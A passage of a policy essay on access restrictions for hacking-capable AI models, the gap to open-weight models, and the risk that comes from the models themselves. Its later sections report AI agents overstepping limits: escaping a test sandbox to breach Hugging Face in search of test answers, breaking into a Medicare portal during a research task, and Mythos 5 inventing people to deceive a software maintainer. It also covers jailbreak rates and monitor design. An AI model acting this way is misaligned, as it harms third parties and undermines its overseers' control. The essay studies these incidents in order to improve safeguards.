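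Secret software flaws can stay usable for a long time. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, according to Anthropic. But an agency that can find new flaws on demand has less reason to stockpile them, and a thief would then want to steal the model itself.

Faster repair lowers the risk from any leak, because an exploit stops working on a machine once its owner installs the fix. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla attributed the increase to both better models and its own better techniques for using them.

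Attackers can also learn from a fix where the flaw was. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but Firefox's code is public and anyone can read the change. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how much attackers could learn from such changes. They gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, only the information available when each of six Firefox versions came out. This included fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

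The model broke all six. A user only had to visit the attacker's page for the attack to read a file from their computer and send it out. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours; the fastest took 12. The published fixes weren't enough for the model to break the newest versions, so it also needed a flaw that nobody had made public. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its October 27 release.

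Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so a beginner couldn't have repeated the whole project for $1,000. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed, though they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and then ship them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which is still slower than an attack that takes 12 hours.

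Most software has no security team like Mozilla's. "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix," David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) about known flaws. VulnCheck also found fixes recorded for fewer than 1% of Anthropic's reported findings. A leaked exploit for a flaw that goes unfixed could stay useful for years.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

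A small group of unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) cited Bloomberg's report that the group had been using the model ever since and still had access. The group reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

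The group could use the model but didn't get a copy of it. This matters because a developer can cut off intruders who are using its servers but can do nothing about a copy of the weights on servers it doesn't control. Still, the intruders weren't among the partners Anthropic had carefully chosen. Anthropic said it was looking into "a report" of the access, so it may have learned of the intrusion from journalists.

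In October the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intruders hadn't reached model weights, source code or conversations with its models. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

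The two incidents show that a company can lose control of access, or of its business records, without losing the model. Neither was the kind of theft assumed in the earlier example, where vetted access was safer only if the yearly chance of losing the weights was below 4.7%. They also provide little evidence about whether the real chance is that low, because a company with a 10% chance of losing its weights each year would still get through nine years out of ten without a loss.

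Anthropic may be less able to protect a copy inside an intelligence agency. A federal court found that Anthropic can't alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon has it. If the NSA runs Mythos on similar terms, which isn't publicly known, Anthropic couldn't detect or stop an insider copying the weights. The NSA surely guards its computers better than an ordinary software vendor does, but foreign intelligence services also try much harder to get into them, and the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA hacking tools.

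### Rivals with closed models

Other American developers quickly caught up with Anthropic. By June 23, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle, a security company with a product to sell, also claimed that its own system beat Mythos in several tests.

In a letter opposing the June directive, more than 100 security experts called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" at finding and weaponising flaws. The Associated Press reported that the signatories included people from Adobe and Nvidia, and that many signatories used competing models, including open-source ones.

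The experts were probably right about June, but that doesn't mean Mythos was ordinary in April. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found early on that Mythos Preview was a step up from previous frontier models, especially in multi-stage attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). AISI later counted OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another April model, among the largest jumps it had seen, so Mythos may have been unusual for only a few weeks.

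The letter also warned that taking away the best tools for cyber defence without good reason was dangerous. This seems to conflict with its claim that other models were about as good, since defenders could have switched to those. Both claims can be true if Mythos was slightly better, or if changing tools in the middle of a repair project was disruptive. Either way, the availability of similar models counts against both Anthropic's restriction and the government's, since neither can do much to keep an ability from attackers who can get it elsewhere.

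The discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, supports the experts. Security researchers found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, The Next Web reported, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. So finding serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on no longer required Mythos. It is less clear how much the researchers' skill contributed, or whether an amateur with the same models would have found anything.

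The PHP flaws also show how outputs leak. Word of them got out early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, according to TechTarget. By October 26, attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

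### Models that anyone can download

A rival with a closed model can still vet its users. But once a developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, anyone can run it on their own computers, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer can't withdraw it. The delay before such an open-weight model appears is the best measure of how long a restriction can keep an ability away from attackers.

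AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July, compared with the six to ten months AISI measured in 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for people with over ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

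AISI also had the models attempt whole attacks on simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show what the models could do against a well-guarded company.

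Safeguards hardly slowed the tests. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI warned that these results couldn't predict how soon an open model would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. AISI's US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had similar findings and rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. But CAISI's full assessment, completed on July 8, described GLM-5.2 as "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

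That gap shrank within weeks. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks of testing and stronger safeguards was a real precaution, but maintainers need much longer to make repairs.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 was good at building complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when releasing open ones looks reckless, but CAISI also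 ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

GLM-5.3 came closer to the Mythos models on some tasks than on others. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. According to a summary of the launch on Tabbit, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into an attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, while Mythos 5 scored 78%. Another open model, Kimi K3, scored 32% when CAISI tested it. Open models have therefore caught up on finding flaws but not yet on exploiting them.

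Epoch AI gives a more cautious estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined results from several tests into one index and found that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, they reached that level around January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Comparison | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Delay |
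|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall hacking ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, building exploits | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Roughly Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Under 5 months |

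The true delay may be somewhat longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks covering many abilities, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Public tests can understate the gap because developers can train models on similar problems, which raises their scores more than their abilities. Release dates also understate the lead of anyone with early access to a model. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it.

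It is also uncertain whether the delay is shrinking. AISI's figures for the delay in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, but for general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average delay of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. A reasonable estimate for hacking is about half a year, give or take a few months.

### What half a year is worth

If the restriction on Mythos was meant to give defenders a head start, its success depends on how many fixes reach users before that head start ends. A short lead doesn't by itself mean the restriction failed, because any head start is temporary.

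Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After four months 66% are left, and after seven months 48%. If they repair 30% a month, only 24% are left after four months. Tripling the repair rate leaves fewer flaws than extending the lead from four months to seven. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend more on getting fixes written and installed than on keeping its model exclusive for a little longer.

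By this measure, the head start worked well for Firefox but, judging by VulnCheck's figures, badly for much of the open-source software that Anthropic scanned. It also favored the chosen partners. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access and argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. A hospital in a country without a Glasswing partner has some reason to agree, although its attackers got GLM-5.3 on the same day it did.

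Governments can't keep any particular level of ability among well-meaning users for more than half a year or so, but the months before then still have value. Mozilla fixed over a year's worth of bugs in one of them. Some people conclude instead that the spread of open models made the whole argument over access pointless. Uren took this view in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June, after the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about AI-assisted attacks. He read the warning as an admission that governments can no longer restrict these abilities to well-meaning users.

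So far the feared wave of attacks hasn't clearly arrived either. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6. This is only mildly reassuring, because the weights had been out for little more than a month and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

Once attackers can download a good enough model, the restrictions on older closed models protect much less. Stealing Mythos Preview today would help a criminal less than it would have in April, because GLM-5.3 can do much of the same work. Similarly, a refusal by Fable stops only attackers who can't or won't use another model. Developers can relax the limits on an ability as it becomes common, and keep the strictest limits for abilities that only their newest models have.

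If nobody could match Mythos for ten years, the NSA could keep entering networks whose owners had no comparable tool for finding their own flaws. Anthropic could no longer describe the restriction as a temporary measure for defenders and would have to justify giving one state a lasting advantage. That state would also have to keep its promises about its conduct for the full ten years.

A half-year delay looks much more like a head start, but an agency that receives every new model can keep renewing its lead. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead could reliably complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. When GLM-5.3 matched much of what Mythos Preview could do,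 Anthropic was already offering Mythos 5.

The individual flaws aren't renewed in the same way. A zero-day that the NSA found with Mythos Preview in April might be within reach of anyone running GLM-5.3 by September, months before the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would normally reconsider it.

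## Does the danger come from the user or from the model?

A model can break into a system its user never asked it to touch, even if nobody steals the model and every user means well. Vetting users does not prevent this. Such break-ins happened several times in the summer of 2026, and in the best-documented cases the user was the company that had trained the model or a government body that tests models.

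### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is harm that the user intends. If a criminal has a model write an exploit and uses it against a hospital, the model has followed its instructions.

An accident is harm that nobody intends, caused by a fault or a false belief. For example, a model might do the right job on the wrong target. The security company Irregular was testing an OpenAI model in an environment mistakenly connected to the internet. According to OpenAI, the model attacked a real website because it mistook the site for part of the simulation.

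A misaligned model does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, often because doing so helps it finish the task. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence agency, cited a small case in which a user's AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, and the user had not asked it to do either.

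The deployer's identity matters most for misuse, which is why developers vet users. It matters less for accidents. A competent deployer checks its equipment and has fewer accidents, but Irregular, whose business is testing models' hacking abilities, still had one. For misalignment, a user's good intentions hardly affect whether the model misbehaves, but the deployer's habits affect what the model can access when it does and how soon anybody notices.

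### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual classifiers to measure their full ability. The models had no direct internet access and could fetch software only through an internal server.

Starting on July 8, the models got around that barrier and reached the internet. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the test answers. Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these processes to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

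Nobody had asked the models to do this. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other copies of itself. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Vetting the user couldn't have helped, because the user was OpenAI, which knew more about these models than any customer could. OpenAI also had warnings. In May, models in training had begun leaving one another notes on the internal server. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5 staff discovered that models had taken administrator control of the server. Staff took the server offline and tightened security on its replacement. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the new escape began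 the next day.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected its models to the breach on July 20, nine days after they first ran commands on those systems.

OpenAI then stopped the test, and on July 25 it ended all training and use of the research model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, since it was also worried about Astra.

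One of those safeguards reverses the default that failed in June. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also set out to isolate its research systems so that a single break-in would no longer give access to the internet. These measures would be equally useful whatever the intentions of the person running the model.

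### A question about medical spending

The breach of an Australian government portal is stronger evidence than the Hugging Face incident that the danger can come from the model. The task in the Australian case was ordinary research, whereas the Hugging Face incident could be attributed to a company telling models to hack things.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents released in the Australian parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual public safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, so the direct harm appears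 to have been small.

OpenAI and the Australian government both responded slowly. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports that the prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

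A rule about who may use a model for hacking wouldn't have covered this case, because nobody was using the agent for hacking. The agent was able to hack and did so when an ordinary task got difficult.

### A government body loses control of Mythos 5

Later that July, Britain's AISI also had an incident. AISI is a government body with a public purpose and security staff, the kind of deployer every vetting scheme would approve. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' classifiers off.

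In ten runs, models acted against real people or organisations on the internet without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 across nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one run in five. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but wrote that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided.

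The one-in-five figure probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. One copy was responsible for most of the activity, and later copies found and used what it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, which led the model to think it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI isn't sure when the model understood that its targets were real. If it thought they were fictional, some of this was closer to an accident than to misalignment, though the maintainer would have had the same malicious code either way.

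| Incident | What the model had to do | What it did | Time until the deployer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Solve a hacking test | Broke into another company to look for the answers | 9 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Research medical spending | Broke into a government portal | Up to 54 days |
| AISI and Mythos 5 | Solve a hacking challenge | Tried to deceive a software maintainer | About 3 days |

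### Testing whether Astra stays in scope

AISI then built a test for this kind of behaviour and ran it on Astra before OpenAI released the model. Astra faced a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the computer and the internet, so Astra couldn't reach anything real.

According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only two of 500 runs (0.4%). This suggests that deployers can make such attacks much less common by writing clear instructions.

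AISI looked closely at runs that were likely to produce violations and found that Astra considered the limits of its task in all of them but often exceeded those limits. It asked the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

The main weakness of the test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, sometimes for good reasons. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake is much less dangerous than these numbers suggest. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. AISI was still investigating when OpenAI published the card.

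OpenAI's own test, which placed a tempting but forbidden target next to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, gave a better result. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol, but a model can score zero on its developer's test and 12% on somebody else's. Apollo Research, which also examined Astra, thought the model's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, because it so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

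Some evidence also comes from ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra redo the next step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's tasks (about one in 1,600), compared with 73 for Sol. This rate isn't comparable to the one serious incident a year per 10,000 users assumed in the earlier worked example, because one person may give a model hundreds of tasks and most flagged actions would do far less damage than a cyberattack. Still, the flagged cases make it hard to set the risk from the model itself at zero for anyone.

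### Would offensive use by a state make this worse?

There is little public evidence about how models behave in state hacking operations, so one has to reason from incidents like these.

An agency needs a model that doesn't refuse to attack. Removing refusals takes away something that might have stopped the model from exceeding its instructions, though it doesn't necessarily cause the model to exceed them. Safeguards were off or reduced in all three incidents, and OpenAI believes its normal ones would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. An agency could keep a monitor running, but most monitors look for deception, stolen passwords and unauthorised access. An offensive operation may involve all three, so the monitor would either raise alarms constantly or need new rules about which break-ins to ignore.

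This kind of work also seems to make the problem more likely. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and the NSA has reportedly tested its model against highly protected foreign networks. A bank can give a model a list of its own machines and forbid everything else, but an agency may not know in advance which machines lie between it and its target, so it would struggle to write instructions as clear as the ones that worked on Astra.

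If a model went out of bounds in only 0.4% of operations, an agency running 500 operations a year would expect two such cases a year and have about an 87% chance of at least one. The rate in real operations could be much higher or lower than in AISI's simulation.

The damage from one such case could be greater too. Suppose an agency uses a model to copy documents from a foreign defence ministry. The model gets stuck and moves into a connected air-defence network to look for a password it could use. The other government discovers the intrusion but can't see the model's instructions. Spying and preparing an attack both begin with breaking in, so during a crisis the government might assume an attack is coming. The agency could explain the mistake only by admitting to the operation, and the other government might not believe the explanation.

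Hugging Face didn't know for days whose model had attacked it. The FBI had been alerted before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In a crisis, a government that suspected a rival would be under more pressure to respond before it knew whose model was responsible.

Secrecy would also slow the repair, because an intelligence agency would have a legal duty to keep quiet. Even without such a duty, OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. In another case, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its agents' attack on a wiki only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

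If Mythos misbehaved at the NSA, Anthropic might never hear about it and so couldn't train the fault away. Everyone else using a version of the same model would then be exposed to a fault that somebody had already discovered.

### How an agency might do better

A well-run agency could be safer than OpenAI was in July. It can test a model on a sealed copy of a foreign network, where a mistake harms nobody, though OpenAI had also described its test environment as highly isolated. Isolation is less useful in the operation itself, because the model has to reach the target.

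Operators' training is a stronger argument. Someone who has spent years breaking into networks will recognise a strange move sooner than an office worker would. But even with the human in the loop that Anthropic reportedly planned to require, nobody could check everything. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from one weekend, and one person would need 47 hours to read them at ten seconds each. A more practical rule would make the model stop for approval before it enters any new network. This would reduce the speed that makes the model attractive, and it would fail if the model didn't detect that it had entered a new network, so the agency's equipment should also enforce the limit.

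States also have some experience limiting tools they can't monitor. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, spread to roughly 100,000 computers. It did little harm to most of them because its makers programmed it to check for particular industrial equipment before sabotaging anything. A model that changes its plan as it goes is harder to restrict this way, but an agency could build similar checks into the programs it lets the model use.

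The last advantage is command responsibility: a commander answers for what happens under their command, and so has a reason to stop an operation that looks wrong. In early July, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp that models were communicating through the server. With a clear chain of command, they might have learned of it. But a commander can't discipline a model for ignoring an order as they would a soldier, because the model has no career to lose. Command responsibility improves control only if the commander understands what the model may do, and it is weak when the facts stay secret.

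Offensive use probably raises the risk overall. A careful agency might have fewer incidents than a company running thousands of automated tests, but each incident could be more dangerous and take longer to correct. Outsiders also can't easily judge how careful a particular agency is.

### What can vary and what can't

The sabotage threshold in Anthropic's policy is one sensible way to make a threshold depend on the deployment. It is based partly on how much people rely on a model and what the model can access, so the same model could be below the threshold on a homework website and above it inside an AI company. Anthropic says the threshold may later apply in government too.

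As it stands, the threshold would cover few hacking operations, because the sabotage must make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. The principle is still useful because it depends on the setting, not on who is trustworthy. A state that connects a model to weapons or foreign networks would meet the threshold sooner than a bank would. Anthropic also recommends that developers support their case for safety with monitoring and with evidence that the model doesn't deceive its users. For a model on a classified network, the agency would have to supply much of that evidence.

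Refusals and classifiers for dangers that come from the user can reasonably vary by deployer, and an agency might need almost none for a lawful task. The threshold should be the same for every deployer, since someone could steal the model from any of them.

When the danger comes from the model, a trusted deployer should not get a looser threshold or weaker basic protections. A model at OpenAI's Critical level can surprise an honest user as easily as a dishonest one. Every deployer of such a model needs to limit what the model can reach, monitor it in real time, and give somebody the authority to stop it. The protections can be stricter where a mistake would do more damage, so an agency working on foreign networks should have more of them than a software company scanning its own code.

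OpenAI separates the two kinds of protection to some extent. Astra refuses some approved users less often, but OpenAI applies misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. A developer could make similar monitoring a condition of supplying an intelligence agency. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks its models to do, so an inspector would have to check that the agency kept the monitor on. The inspector would need a security clearance and couldn't report to the people running the operation.
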